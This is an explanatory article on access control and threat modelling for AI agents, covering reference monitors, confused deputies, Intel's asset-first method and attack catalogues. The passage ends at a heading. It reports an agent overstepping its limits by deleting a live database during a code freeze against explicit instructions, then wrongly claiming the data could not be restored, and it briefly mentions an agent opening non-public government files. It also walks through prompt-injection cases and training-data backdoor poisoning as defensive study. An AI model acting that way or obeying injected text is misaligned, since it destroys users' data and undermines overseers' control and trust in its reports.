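# Access control and threat modelling for AI agents that can reach sensitive resources

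## Assets, permissions and the check in front of a resource

Access control is the branch of computer security concerned with who may do what to which resource, such as who may read a file, change a row in a database or send a message from a company's account. It is about as old as shared computers. In the last few years it has had to cover a new kind of user, the AI agent, a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through software tools. For example, an employee types one sentence, and the agent reads a complaint, looks up the order, works out the refund and sends the reply.

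An agent's model produces only text. To act, it writes a tool call, a structured request to run a named function with given arguments, such as `read_customer(id=4417)`. Many agents get their functions from MCP servers, programs that offer tools and data to agents through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol. Ordinary software runs the requested function and returns the result to the model as text. So everything an agent does to the outside world passes through ordinary software, where a programmer can put a check.

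It is harder to say in advance what the check should let through. A conventional program follows routes written into its code. Zhou and Zhang's survey of recent work, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), describes an agent as assembling its route while it runs, from text that mixes instructions with whatever it has come across on the way. Their example is an assistant that has to prepare a report from approved records and deliver it to a named recipient. It can process the records locally or send them to a hosted analysis service. Both routes may produce the same report, but the second gives the records to another company. The person who asked for the report has not obviously agreed to that, and the finished report doesn't show whether they did.

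Two words need separating here. A permission is a rule allowing a stated operation on a stated resource. A grant is the part of a user's authority that the user hands to an agent for a task, under stated conditions. With agents, the user makes the grant before anyone knows the plan. If it is too narrow, the agent cannot find out what the task requires; if it is too wide, it covers things the task never required. Zhou and Zhang write the aim as a search problem. Let Π_q(g) be the set of plans that reach goal g at quality q or better, A(π) the permissions that a plan π requires, and G the permissions available under the current grant. The agent should look for

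π ∈ Π_q(g) such that A(π) ⊆ G,

and if it finds no such plan it can propose a wider grant, offer a reduced result or go back to the user with a question. On this view permissions attach to plans more than to tasks. Somebody could strip the hosted-service plan down to the bare minimum it needs and still leave the agent with more access than the local plan would have used. The formula is a target only. How a system would find all the adequate plans is open, and Zhou and Zhang concede that it may be impossible to rank some of them, for instance where one plan reads sensitive data locally and another sends data to an outside service.

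### Two starting points for a threat model

A threat model is a structured account of what needs protection, what could go wrong and which defences address it. Many people would start with the attacker. A company that runs an agent might list an outsider with a stolen password, an employee who abuses their access, a document with instructions planted in it, and the model itself, which may misread a request or take an unwanted action. It would then choose a defence for each, with stronger logins against the outsider, monitoring for staff, filters on incoming text and better training for the model.

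The other starting point is the asset, something of value that needs protection, such as a customer database, a signing key (the secret a company uses to prove that software is its own) or the weights of a trained model. In asset-first threat modelling, the analyst takes each asset and asks what harm could come to it. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, uses a division that is still useful: someone reads the information without authority, changes it without authority, or prevents the rightful users from using it.

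The argument against relying on assumptions about the attacker is old. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported to the US Air Force on computers that people with different security clearances would have to share. Until then, the defence had been a barrier around the machine and its users, and every user had to be cleared for the most secret item inside. That rule eliminated the internal threat by definition. The threat returned once the Air Force wanted users with lower clearances on the same machine, because a legitimate user could write a program that subverted the operating system from within. Anderson also doubted the value of testing a system by hiring people to break in. Every such team he knew of had succeeded, and he argued that if one ever failed, the owner would still not know whether the system was secure.

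Nearly fifty years later, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) drew a similar lesson for company networks. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020) describes firms that defended the edge of the network and gave anyone who got past it broad access inside. The alternative, which it calls "zero trust", is to assume that an attacker is already present, grant no trust based on where a request comes from, and move the protection to each resource.

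One check at the asset can protect against several sources of harm because they all have to end in the same request. Suppose an agent handling one complaint requests the whole customer table. The cause could be text planted by an attacker, a dishonest employee, a thief using the employee's account, or a mistake by the model. A rule that allows access only to the record attached to the complaint blocks the request in all four cases, without anyone having to identify the cause first.

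A check in front of a resource does not stop a requester from misusing access it is allowed to have. Rose and colleagues give the example of an attacker with the credentials and company laptop of someone in human resources, who may still get into the employee database because the account has access to it. The same applies to an agent misled into misusing a record it is allowed to read. Asset-first modelling also depends on a complete inventory, because a forgotten database has no check in front of it. This is why methods such as Intel's put so much work into listing assets. The analyst also still has to consider which attackers could alter the check.

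### One request, step by step

In a hypothetical case, a support clerk at an online shop tells an agent to answer a complaint about a late parcel. The agent needs the delivery address and the order history, so it calls `read_customer(id=4417)`.

Before the call reaches the database, it goes to an enforcement point (NIST's term is policy enforcement point, or PEP), which intercepts requests and allows or blocks them. The enforcement point holds the call and sends a description of it to the decision point (policy decision point, or PDP), which evaluates the policy and returns a decision to allow or block the call. The description includes the principal, which is the user, agent or service on whose identity the decision is based. Two identities matter here, the agent's own and that of the clerk it works for. The software around the model must supply both, because the model could write anyone's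 name into its own call.

The decision point then weighs the principal, operation, resource and context. Rose and colleagues list the kinds of information it may draw on: the request itself, a database of subjects and their privileges, the known state of the company's devices, the minimum requirements set by the resource's owner, and reports of current attacks. In the shop, it might check whether the agent is registered, whether the complaint is on the clerk's list, whether the operation is a read or a change, and whether the same agent has fetched three hundred other records in the last minute. A simple policy could allow one of the agent's requests and refuse another within the same conversation.

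| Request by the clerk's agent | Context | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Read record 4417 | The clerk is handling this customer's complaint | Allow |
| Read record 4418 | This customer has no open complaint | Deny |
| Read all customer records | The clerk is handling one complaint | Deny |
| Refund €400 to customer 4417 | The clerk's own limit is €100 | Ask a supervisor |

NIST's decision point has two parts. A policy engine makes and logs the decision, and a policy administrator carries it out by configuring the enforcement point and issuing any temporary credential the session needs. The engine can grant access, deny it or revoke it later. The third answer in the table, to ask a person, appears more in the work on agents, where Zhou and Zhang describe policies in which users set reusable allow, ask and deny rules. They call the person's explicit confirmation an approval. Asking takes time and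 attention, so they suggest letting one approval cover further calls that stay within what the person approved.

Once the decision is "allow", the enforcement point lets the call through and the database returns the record. In a zero-trust design, access to one resource does not grant access to another, so if the agent next tries to send the address to a courier company, that request needs its own decision.

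Rose and colleagues use an airport to explain where to place the check. Passengers go through one security checkpoint into the terminal, where everyone is trusted to the level of that checkpoint. The checkpoint cannot apply rules to what happens beyond it. Moving the check closer to the resource shrinks the trusted area behind it. An agent that logs in once and may then call every tool is like a passenger in the terminal. The check could instead be placed at the agent's tool interface, around an MCP server, in the operating system or at the database, and each position covers different routes to the resource.

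Concentrating decisions in one component creates risks. An administrator with access to the rules can change them without approval or make a mistake, and an attacker who takes over the policy administrator can grant access that the policy would have denied. If the decision point becomes unreachable, work stops. Rose and colleagues recommend logging and auditing every change to the component's configuration. They also recommend running copies in several places, which they say reduces the risk of an outage but doesn't remove it.

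### What the check itself has to satisfy

All this depends on assurance that requests go through the check. The classic statement of that assurance is the reference monitor, a set of design requirements for any mechanism that enforces an access policy, which Anderson's study introduced to the field. NIST's catalogue of security controls, in the entry that CSF Tools' *AC-25* reproduces, requires a mechanism that is tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough to analyse and test completely. A common four-part version adds that nobody can bypass it.

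With agents, bypassing a check and failing to invoke it are different faults. Suppose the shop's agent can also run commands on a server where a configuration file contains the database password. The agent can then bypass the check by using the password to reach the table directly, and no policy on `read_customer` can prevent this. If the agent can reach the table only through `read_customer`, but the software checks the first call and allows the next fifty without checking them, the check is not always invoked.

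Tamper-proofing fails when an agent with permission to write files can edit the file that holds the rules. Anderson had a similar worry about human users, who might modify the operating system to suspend its controls. An engineer can test a page of rules against every combination of role and operation, but nobody can test a language model that way. A decision point that uses a second model to judge the first one's requests therefore does not meet the size requirement, however often it answers correctly.

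Saltzer and Schroeder proposed eight design principles for protection mechanisms because no one knew how to build a system without flaws. They meant these as warnings that a design needs another look, not as absolute rules. Three of the principles appear in nearly all the work on agents.

Least privilege is the principle that a program should hold only the permissions its task needs. Saltzer and Schroeder justified it mainly on the grounds that it limits the damage from an accident or error. This makes it suitable for agents, because the benefit doesn't depend on anyone meaning harm. Least privilege also shortens the list of programs to examine after a misuse.

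Under fail-safe defaults, the system refuses access unless a rule permits it. The alternative is to allow everything except what a rule forbids, for example by giving an agent a full command line and blocking a list of dangerous commands. Saltzer and Schroeder favour refusal by default because of how each design fails. If a rule that should grant access contains a mistake, a legitimate user is refused and complains, and somebody repairs the rule. A mistake in a rule that should forbid access lets the request succeed, and in normal use nobody notices.

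Complete mediation requires the system to check every access to a protected resource. The system therefore needs a reliable way to identify the source of each request. Reusing the result of an earlier check saves time but is questionable, because the requester's permissions may have changed since.

Checking each of an agent's requests separately can be insufficient. Zhou and Zhang imagine an agent with authority to buy one item that delegates the task to two purchasing agents, each with permission to buy one. Both stay within their limit, but the user ends up with two items. The decision point can prevent this by keeping a shared count, and by checking the count and reserving the item in a single indivisible step, so that the second purchase is refused. An agent may also buy twice if a purchase times out and it tries again without knowing whether the first order went through. Conventional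 systems give each operation a fixed identifier so that the shop's server can recognise a repeat. But an agent may reword the order, split it in two or use a different tool when it retries, and then the identifiers no longer match.

### Three ways of writing the rule

The decision point needs rules in some form, and three forms recur.

Role-based rules attach permissions to a job, and a principal gets them by holding the job:

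`role support may read customer_record`

This is easy to write and review. It is also coarse, since the line above gives every support agent access to every customer's record at all times. Rose and colleagues recommend granting privileges to each subject individually, not simply because the subject fits a role.

Attribute-based rules compute the answer from facts about the request. Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues (2014), writing for NIST, define the method as evaluating attributes of the subject, the object, the requested operation and sometimes the environment against a policy. For the shop:

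`allow read if complaint.customer = record.id and complaint.status = open and complaint.clerk = agent.acts_for`

This rule comes much closer to what the clerk's manager would want, but it relies on more assumptions. If the complaints system leaves old cases open, for example, the rule lets the agent read records it no longer needs.

The third form puts the permission in the hands of the requester. A capability, in Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary, is an unforgeable ticket that proves its presenter has access to the object it names:

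`ticket 81: read customer_record 4417, expires 17:00`

When an agent presents a capability, or ticket, the enforcement point verifies the ticket and doesn't need to look up who holds it. With an access control list, each resource instead has a list of the principals who may use it. Tickets are a natural way to give an agent access to just one record for one afternoon, but they work for whoever presents them, so anyone who obtains a leaked ticket gets its permissions. The best-known argument for capabilities concerns a program that caused harm while acting within its permissions.

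### The confused deputy and prompt injection

In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) tells what he calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers used a compiler, a program that turns source code into something the machine can run. The compiler kept statistics in a file in its own directory, so the operators had given it permission to write to that directory, which also held the company's billing records. Customers could name a file to receive debugging output, and one customer named the billing file. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write there, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

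A confused deputy is a program that is induced to use its legitimate permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them. Every line of the compiler's code was correct when its author wrote it. Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the operators and the customer, and being unable to specify which it was using for a given file. Tymshare first added a command for switching between the two. Some programs soon needed more than two, and by then the rules for opening a file had grown to fourteen logical operators. Capabilities avoid this form of the problem. The operators give the compiler a ticket for the statistics file, and the customer supplies one for the output file. A customer who has no ticket for the billing file cannot give the compiler one.

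Hardy was senior architect at Key Logic, which had built an operating system on this principle. He reports, without giving figures, that such systems were usually smaller than those with access lists and performed excellently. He also warns that adding capabilities to a traditional system sometimes combined the drawbacks of both approaches. This is a concern for agents because most of them run on ordinary accounts and roles.

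An agent is unusually easy to turn into a confused deputy because a language model receives both its instructions and its input as text, whereas Hardy's compiler kept them apart. Prompt injection is text placed in material an agent reads that the agent then follows as an instruction. In Zhou and Zhang's report example, the user's grant allows the agent to send a summary to the partner's contact, and a trusted directory identifies that contact as Alice. A document the agent retrieves contains an instruction to copy in Bob as well. The agent has permission to send mail, but whoever wrote that instruction has no authority over the report. If Bob receives a copy, the agent has served as a confused deputy. In a 2020 NIST publication, Rose and colleagues warned that an attacker might trick a software agent into performing a task that the attacker has no privilege to perform.

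Zhou and Zhang address this by asking which decisions each source may influence. The directory may determine who Alice is, because that fills in a choice the user already made. The document may supply facts for the summary, but it may not add a recipient, because that enlarges the grant and only someone with authority over the grant can do that. Limiting the form of an answer does not replace this check. If a workflow accepts only "yes" or "no" on whether a draft is approved for release, a "yes" from the wrong source would still send confidential material out of the company.

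A check in front of the mail service can stop the copy to Bob without detecting the injection at all, provided it has the recipient to go on. Often it does not. Zhou and Zhang describe a policy that correctly names both the summary and Alice, which the system then turns into a credential meaning only "may send mail". The mail service verifies the credential, finds it genuine and delivers to Bob. They state what went wrong as a condition. If P is the approved policy, M(P) the credentials and rules that implement it, E(M(P)) everything those controls let happen, and α a translation of those effects back into the terms of the policy, then

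α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧,

where ⟦P⟧ is the set of effects that the policy allows. Delivery to Bob lies outside ⟦P⟧, so the condition fails although every component did its own job. A program can test the condition mechanically only where the policy and the descriptions of the tools are in a sufficiently simple formal language, where α leaves out no possible effect, and where the agent has no unchecked route to the outside. Much depends on those descriptions being right. If a tool starts forwarding data to a new service while its name and arguments stay the same, the old description no longer covers what it does. Revoking the credential afterwards blocks the next message, but Bob keeps the one he has.

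## Intel's method for finding threats from a list of assets

A shop can write an access rule for its customer records only after somebody has noticed that the records need one. In 2025, Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, three researchers at Intel, proposed a systematic, asset-first method for finding such needs in systems built around AI models, including agents. They objected that most existing methods start from a catalogue of attacks and have the analyst trace each one through the product, so every newly published attack means going through the product again. In the Intel method, the analyst describes the product once, by writing down what an attacker could do to each asset, and compares each new attack with that description.

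An asset can be valuable in itself or only because it protects something else. For example, a thief who wants encrypted personal data has to read both the encrypted file and the key, so the key belongs on the list of assets even though nobody would steal it for its own sake.

### Eight types of asset

The Intel researchers sort the AI parts of a product into eight types. The table's right-hand column applies these types to the online shop's support agent.

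| Asset type | What it covers | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Prompts, added context, tool descriptions, tool results | The clerk's request and the record that comes back from the database |
| Outputs | Generated text, error messages, tool calls | The reply to the customer and the call that requests a refund |
| Output details | Confidence scores, sources, explanations | The documents the agent cites for its answer |
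| Datasets | Data for training, tuning, testing or retrieval | Old complaints that the shop used to tune the model |
| Model parameters | Weights, activations, updates | The weights of the tuned model |
| Hyperparameters | Settings for the model, its training and its data | The rule for choosing which old complaints to train on |
| Validation and monitoring criteria | Thresholds that data or a model must meet | The rate of wrong refunds that sets off an alarm |
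| Validation and monitoring results | What the tests and monitors report | The weekly error figures |

The table has no row for the customer database. It lists the database's contents as an input once the agent has read them, and a request to change the database as a tool call, which is an output. The database itself is a conventional asset that the shop's ordinary security analysis should already list. An analyst who used only the eight types could describe the agent thoroughly and still overlook the database, which the shop most wants to protect.

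Control over one asset often gives some control over another. Someone who can rewrite one of a dataset's two sources can add material to the dataset without seeing the rest of it. A trained model retains traces of its training data, so someone who can query the model may learn something about files they can't open. When one agent's output becomes another agent's input, someone who controls the first agent also has some control over the second, though usually less.

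### Nine capabilities

Saltzer and Schroeder distinguished reading, changing and withholding information. The Intel researchers split reading into four capabilities and changing into four more, and leave withholding undivided. They also specify which capabilities imply others, so that an analyst who finds a flaw records only the strongest capability it provides.

| Capability over an asset | Meaning | What else it gives |
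|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Read all of it | Partially inspect, indirectly inspect |
| Partially inspect | Read some of it | Indirectly inspect |
| Indirectly inspect | Infer its properties from its use or effects | Nothing |
| Monitor | See whether and how often something uses it | Nothing |
| Make arbitrary changes | Alter any of it | Everything except monitor |
| Make limited changes | Alter part of it, or alter it under constraints such as staying unnoticed | Partially inspect, indirectly inspect, influence, contribute |
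| Influence | Affect it through a related asset | Indirectly inspect |
| Contribute | Add to it without being able to read it | Influence and indirectly inspect, for the attacker's own data only |
| Withhold | Stop others from using it | Nothing |

Some of these rules assume capabilities that an attacker may not have. For example, the table treats "make arbitrary changes" as including "inspect", but on many computers a program can have permission to overwrite a file it cannot read. The researchers chose to be cautious, and a defender who knows that an attacker lacks the weaker capability can rule it out.

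"Contribute" is the capability that matters most for agents. In one of the researchers' examples, an attacker controls a tool's description and can write anything into it, but cannot see the user's request. The software then joins the description and the request into one prompt. This gives the attacker "contribute" over that prompt, which is enough for a prompt injection. An attacker may not need to break in to get this capability, because anyone who can email a company whose agent reads the mail can contribute to the agent's inputs.

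### Matching attacks to the product

The analyst first goes through the stages of the product's life, from collecting data through training to daily use. At each stage the analyst lists the assets, looks for ways to attack them and records the results as pairs of an asset and a capability. The researchers call the set of pairs the adversary's footprint. Compiling it can show where to remove permissions before anyone considers a particular attack. For instance, a training program needs to read its dataset but not change it, so the company can deny it write access. An attacker who takes over the program then cannot use it to tamper with the source data.

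Bought-in components need different treatment, because the shop cannot see how its supplier trained the model. Almost every attack would apply if the shop assumed that attackers had full control over the training, so the method has the analyst write down a more limited assumption and justify it, for example with records of where the component came from, the producer's reputation, or the amount of outside research on it. The assumption goes into the footprint in the same form as the other pairs. Reputation is weak evidence, since a respected supplier's data can also be poisoned. But writing the assumption down lets others challenge it, and another team using the same model can adopt it after confirming that the justification still holds.

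Separately from any product, somebody breaks each known attack down into the minimum capabilities it needs. These have to be minimums, because an entry that asked for more than the attack really needs would hide the threat from weaker attackers. The last step of the threat analysis compares the two. Let F be the footprint, F↑ the footprint together with everything it implies, and R(t) the requirements of attack t. The attack is in scope when

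R(t) ⊆ F↑.

This has the same form as Zhou and Zhang's condition on plans, which lets an agent carry out a plan if the permissions it needs lie within the grant, except that here the plan is an attacker's. If an attack is out of scope, the program records which requirement nobody can meet. If it is in scope, the program lists the flaws and assumptions that would let it happen, and the analyst looks for a defence, which need not be at the flaw. For example, a carmaker worried about a tampered vision model could compare the model's output with a laser sensor's readings instead of paying to retrain it.

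Each half can change independently. When researchers publish a new attack, someone writes down its requirements and reruns the comparison. The Intel team says it has built a program that does the comparison. When the paper came out, the team was still building the program's catalogue of attacks.

### A backdoor, in scope and out of scope

The paper works through an attack on an image classifier that screens advertisements for unacceptable content. In a backdoor attack, someone gets examples with a hidden pattern into the training data, labelled as harmless. The trained classifier then passes any image that carries the pattern. The attacker has to do two things, plant the examples and later submit an advertisement with the pattern in it. As a set:

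R = {(training data, contribute), (inputs, make limited changes)}

Suppose a hypothetical advertising platform retrains its classifier every month on the advertisements its customers have sent in. An advertiser can add to the training data and has full control over the images it submits, so

F = {(training data, contribute), (inputs, make arbitrary changes)}.

The first pair meets the first requirement exactly. The second pair is stronger than the attack needs, and it implies the second requirement, "make limited changes". Both requirements are in F↑, so the attack is in scope.

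A second platform trains its classifier from scratch on an archive of its own pictures, on machines that no outsider can reach, and never adds customers' advertisements. An advertiser there still controls the inputs and learns whether each image passed:

F = {(inputs, make arbitrary changes), (outputs, partially inspect)}

Nothing in this set gives "contribute" on the training data, so the attack is out of scope, and the analyst can record that reason in one line. If the platform began starting from a downloaded model to save money, its own archive would no longer contain all the training data. Whether the attack was in scope would then depend on the assumption about whoever trained the original model.

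The choice of minimum matters in this example because an analyst who had set it at "make limited changes" would have cleared the first platform. The paper describes four ways of getting at the training data. An attacker might alter a public dataset, tamper with the victim's data during collection or storage, compromise a software library that modifies the data just before training, or feed examples into a retraining process. The first three let the attacker change existing data to some extent. With the fourth, the attacker can only add data and has no foothold in the victim's systems.

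### When two attackers hold one capability each

The published matching procedure has a weakness when there is more than one attacker. It reports an attack as in scope if the footprint contains a capability that satisfies each requirement, even if different attackers hold those capabilities. Suppose that on a third platform an employee can add to the training data but not submit advertisements, while an outside advertiser can submit advertisements but not change the training data. The footprint contains both pairs, so the procedure reports a backdoor threat, although neither person could carry out the attack alone.

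The Intel researchers recommend considering each kind of adversary separately and keeping the results apart in the second phase. Their pseudocode doesn't do this, because it stores an asset and a capability but not who holds them. The fix is to keep a footprint Fₐ for each adversary a, and to count the attack as in scope if R(t) ⊆ Fₐ↑ for some a.

Testing footprints separately can also lead an analyst to dismiss a real threat. If the employee and the advertiser might work together, the analyst should test their combined footprint. The employee can probably also open an advertising account like anybody else, so an insider's footprint should include whatever the public can do. With that access included, the insider can meet both requirements alone.

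### A coding agent

The paper's agent example is AutoRust, an assistant that writes programs in Rust, compiles them with the build tool Cargo, corrects the errors and saves the result to the project. The researchers list its assets as two models (one writes code, the other interprets errors), the environment in which it runs commands, a record of how its programs performed, the project's source code, and credentials for the company's private store of software packages.

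Intel uses this method to analyse dependency confusion, an attack on the way build tools fetch packages. An attacker publishes a malicious package in a public store under the same name as a company's internal package. If the project's configuration does not specify which store to use, the build tool may fetch the attacker's package, which then runs with the project's privileges. The attack requires a change to the project's configuration, a build, and knowledge of how the company has set up its private store.

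AutoRust's attacker has no account on the company's machines. AutoRust has permission to edit the configuration and start a build, because its job requires both. The attacker can use these permissions by influencing what AutoRust writes, which makes AutoRust a confused deputy. An analyst who recorded only what attackers can do with their own permissions would miss this threat, so the footprint of everyone who can affect an agent's input has to include the agent's permissions.

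The example also shows that listing requirements takes a lot of judgement. The researchers include influence over the code-writing model as a fourth requirement in the text but omit it from their summary table. Neither version includes the ability to publish in the public store. Anyone may have that ability, but the attack fails without it, and a program that compares sets cannot correct an incomplete entry.

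Some of the proposed defences act on the model, such as training it to always name the store. Others act on the surrounding software. The company can wrap the build tool in a program that always uses the private store, compare packages with recorded checksums, require a person to approve any change to the list of dependencies, and run builds in an isolated environment. Training may make the mistake rarer, but the wrapper prevents it whatever the model writes, as long as the agent cannot start the original build tool another way.

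By this point the analysis has largely stopped using the nine capabilities. The requirements for AutoRust are written in terms of write access, read access and the ability to execute a command. The tables for the paper's other case, a system that answers employees' questions from company documents, use "read", "write" and "execute", though one row still uses "contribute". "Execute" is not one of the nine. The researchers conclude that this system's document store is well protected and that a carefully worded prompt might get past the filter around the model, but they don't report trying this. It isn't clear that the finer scale of nine capabilities helped them reach that conclusion.

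The paper also doesn't compare the method with any other. It doesn't report how many threats the method found or missed, how long the work took, or any trial with outside analysts. The claim that asset-first analysis scales better is therefore supported only by reasoning. That reasoning is convincing about the effort needed to add an attack, but it doesn't establish how long the first map takes to make or whether two analysts would draw the same one.

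### ThreatFinderAI and its seven users

An earlier asset-first tool, ThreatFinderAI, did get a trial with users. *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (Von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues, 2024) presents this open-source program, which takes the user through seven steps. The user names a key asset and the property to protect, such as the confidentiality of customer data, and then draws the system with a library of 72 symbols for AI-related assets. The program identifies the assets in the drawing and looks up threats to them in public catalogues. The user keeps the relevant threats, and the program proposes countermeasures. An optional seventh step turns experts' estimates into a range of financial losses.

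For the trial, four experts first built a threat model of a real platform, then in development, for sharing and analysing clinical data, and identified 44 threats. Seven other people, none of whom claimed any knowledge of cybersecurity, then modelled the same platform with the tool. The experts judged that four of the seven had found all the relevant threats. One of the four was a pharmacist who had struggled to identify the assets. The paper's summary overstates this result by crediting the participants as a group with finding everything.

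The participants also had an easier task than the experts, who had collected their threats by hand from industry reports and research papers. ThreatFinderAI's catalogue holds 96 threats, including all 44 of the experts'. A participant who drew the right assets and accepted every suggestion would have found all the experts' threats, but more than half of the list would not have been in the experts' model. The paper doesn't report how many irrelevant threats people kept, and the trial had no comparison group working without the tool. On a standard usability questionnaire scored from 0 to 100, the seven participants gave the tool between 45 and 85, with an average of 62. The trial makes it plausible that a good catalogue lets beginners produce a usable first draft. Von der Assen and colleagues don't claim much more than this, and they recommend further analysis by experts or with other tools.

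They also applied the tool at a legal advice firm that was considering using a language model to draft objection letters. The firm chose the confidentiality of customer data as its goal. The program found ten assets in the drawing and kept the four relevant to that goal. The analysis then set aside one of the four, the case files, because they came from an outside service and were not directly critical to the firm. But an asset that is unimportant to its holder can still cause an expensive problem once a model has copied from it. One of the two risks left at the end was a legal dispute over copyrighted material from the case files appearing in a letter. The simulation's middle estimate of that loss was about 292,000 Swiss francs.

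### Methods that start elsewhere

MITRE, a US research organisation, publishes *ATLAS* (2026), the best-known catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The July 2026 version groups techniques under 16 tactics, which are the attacker's goals, such as gaining initial access, obtaining higher permissions or getting data out. Labels show which kinds of system a technique applies to, including agents, and whether it is feasible, demonstrated or realised. In October 2025 MITRE added a tactic for moving from one system to another. In the tactic's description, MITRE warns that agents are attractive targets because they commonly have more permissions than ordinary user accounts.

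Analysts can use such a catalogue to learn from real attacks, which they cannot do with a list of assets. MITRE (2026) investigated OpenClaw, an open-source agent that works without continuous human oversight. It mapped the attack patterns to ATLAS techniques and deduced which techniques attackers depend on. A defender with money for only one new check could use this finding to choose it.

STRIDE, a method from Microsoft, starts from a drawing of the system. The name stands for six kinds of threat: spoofing an identity, tampering, repudiation (denying that one did something), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure, in which the analyst draws the outside parties, processes, data stores and flows, and checks each for the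 threats that go with its type. For a data store, for example, the analyst checks for information disclosure. STRIDE is closer to the Intel method than ATLAS is, because the analyst looks at parts of the product before thinking of a particular attack. The paper also cites a study that found STRIDE relatively time-consuming and prone to missing threats.

Schneider (2026), in *Threat modeling agentic AI*, argues from his own security reviews that checking one component at a time misses what is distinctive about agents. In his example, an office assistant's mailbox has proper authentication, its retrieval system filters documents, access to the model is controlled, and every tool is on an approved list. Without breaking any of these controls, an attacker can still send a message that the assistant later retrieves and that leads it to change its plan and send data out through an approved tool.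 Schneider traces such scenarios from the agent's inputs through its planning, tools and memory to other agents, then draws the worst of them as trees of steps. *ASTRIDE* (2025) instead extends the STRIDE mnemonic with a seventh category for attacks specific to AI agents.

The Intel method addresses part of this objection. An analyst can record that anyone who sends email has "contribute" access to the assistant's inputs, then trace the connection from inputs to outputs and so to tool calls. But the paper mostly discusses vulnerabilities, so the analyst has to remember to include access that the company allows on purpose. A set of requirements also has no order, so it doesn't show where a check between the inputs and the tool calls would stop an attack.

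A third starting point is a short list of priorities. In December 2025 the security community OWASP (2025) published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, with input from more than 100 contributors. The ten risks are hijacking of the agent's goal, misuse of tools, abuse of identity and privilege, compromised suppliers, unexpected code execution, poisoned memory, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of people's trust in the agent, and rogue agents. SANS, which sells security training, says eight of them are fundamentally identity and authorisation failures. A table that OWASP published in May 2026 gives somewhat firmer support for the link to access control. It matches the ten risks to the requirements of AIUC-1, a certification standard for agents. On Schneider's reading, the table lists the requirements to prevent unauthorised actions and to restrict unsafe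 tool calls as main defences against six risks each. He warns that a requirement can be relevant to a risk without stopping a particular attack.

### The case for starting from assets, and its limits

The Intel researchers think defenders do best by combining the approaches, and the structure of their method supports this view. Only the first half starts from assets. In the second half, someone still has to collect attacks and break them down, and ATLAS is an obvious source. The method can't match an attack that nobody has entered. The footprint still gives some protection against unknown attacks, because an analyst who sees that outsiders can read a dataset can restrict access without waiting for a named attack.

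The stronger arguments for starting with assets are that people with different expertise can divide the work and that the product description stays useful as attacks multiply. A hardware specialist who doesn't know what an AI attacker would do next can still report that a fault would let someone alter a model's weights, and a colleague can look up the rest in a catalogue. However, the inventory needs updating whenever an agent gains a new tool or data source. The footprint also covers only what adversaries can do, so it leaves out an agent that destroys data by mistake.

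Only one of these works compares asset-first and attack-first methods side by side, and neither was clearly better. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues applied three methods to a company's system that reads customers' emails and writes market reports. One method groups assets and applies STRIDE to each group, another (ADMIn) starts from attacks, and the third is ThreatFinderAI. They did not test Intel's method. They compared the threats found with an older OWASP list, the Top 10 for applications built on large language models. One category on that list did not apply to the system.

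| OWASP category | Asset groups with STRIDE | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Missed | Found | Found |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Found | Found | Found |
| Data and model poisoning | Found | Found | Found |
| Unbounded consumption of computing resources | Found | Found | Found |
| Supply chain, output handling, excessive agency, system prompt leakage, misinformation | Missed | Missed | Missed |

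The two asset-first methods gave different results for prompt injection, and the attack-first method covered the same categories as the better of the two. The contents of each method's catalogue seem to have mattered more than whether the analyst started from assets or attacks. Seven members of the development team rated ThreatFinderAI highest on every question, but they had read a report on the three methods and had not used any of them. The comparison covered only one system, and the researchers used their own judgement to sort threats into categories, leaving out doubtful cases.

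The shared gap at "excessive agency" is a problem for anyone securing an agent, because the category covers systems with more power to act than is safe. The Intel method might not close this gap. The analyst considers what an attacker could do with the agent's access without asking what access the agent's task requires, and so finds an unnecessary permission only if an attack in the catalogue uses it.

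## Two incidents: a deleted database and files opened on a Medicare portal

An agent can also do damage without an attacker. In July 2025 a coding agent from Replit, a company whose customers build software by describing what they want, deleted a customer's live database. In June 2026 an agent that OpenAI was training and evaluating opened non-public files on an Australian government website. No outside attacker appears in the accounts of either incident, and each agent was working on a legitimately assigned task.

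### Replit's agent and the code freeze

Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's agent and posting his progress on X. The application's database held records on more than 1,200 executives and about as many companies. After about a week, Lemkin declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. The agent also had a standing instruction not to make changes without his explicit permission. During the freeze, the agent ran a command that wiped the live data.

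Lemkin asked the agent what had happened and posted its answers. The agent replied that it had ignored the freeze and deleted the database in a panic because the database looked empty. These replies are weak evidence about the cause, because a language model asked to explain a failure writes a plausible explanation and has no dependable record of why it produced an earlier command. The agent also told Lemkin that the data could not be restored, but he recovered it with Replit's rollback feature.

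Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, gave a more useful explanation on X. He wrote that an agent in development had deleted data from the production database, and that this should never be possible. To prevent this, software companies usually keep a development database of test data, which programmers can safely ruin, separate from the production database that serves real users. In Lemkin's project, the agent could reach the live data while doing development work. The deletion went through, so the agent's credentials must have allowed it, and the database processed it like any other valid command.

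Lemkin complained that Replit gave him no way to enforce a freeze. He could tell the agent to freeze, but the instruction did not change the permissions of the agent's database account. Only Replit could link the two, because it ran the platform and supplied the credentials.

Within days, Masad announced that Replit had begun separating development and production databases automatically, so an agent that repeated the mistake would empty a test database instead of deleting customers' data. Replit was also working on a mode in which the agent could discuss and plan but would have no means of changing the code, which comes closer to what Lemkin wanted from his freeze.

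Separation protects the live data only if the agent has no way around it, such as a production password in a file it can read. Changes to the table structure also have to reach production, normally when the customer publishes a new version, and a faulty change can then destroy data. Publishing therefore needs its own check, such as a preview of the change and a person's approval. Backups are still necessary because a check can be wrong, though restoring one doesn't undo a leak.

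### An instruction and a permission

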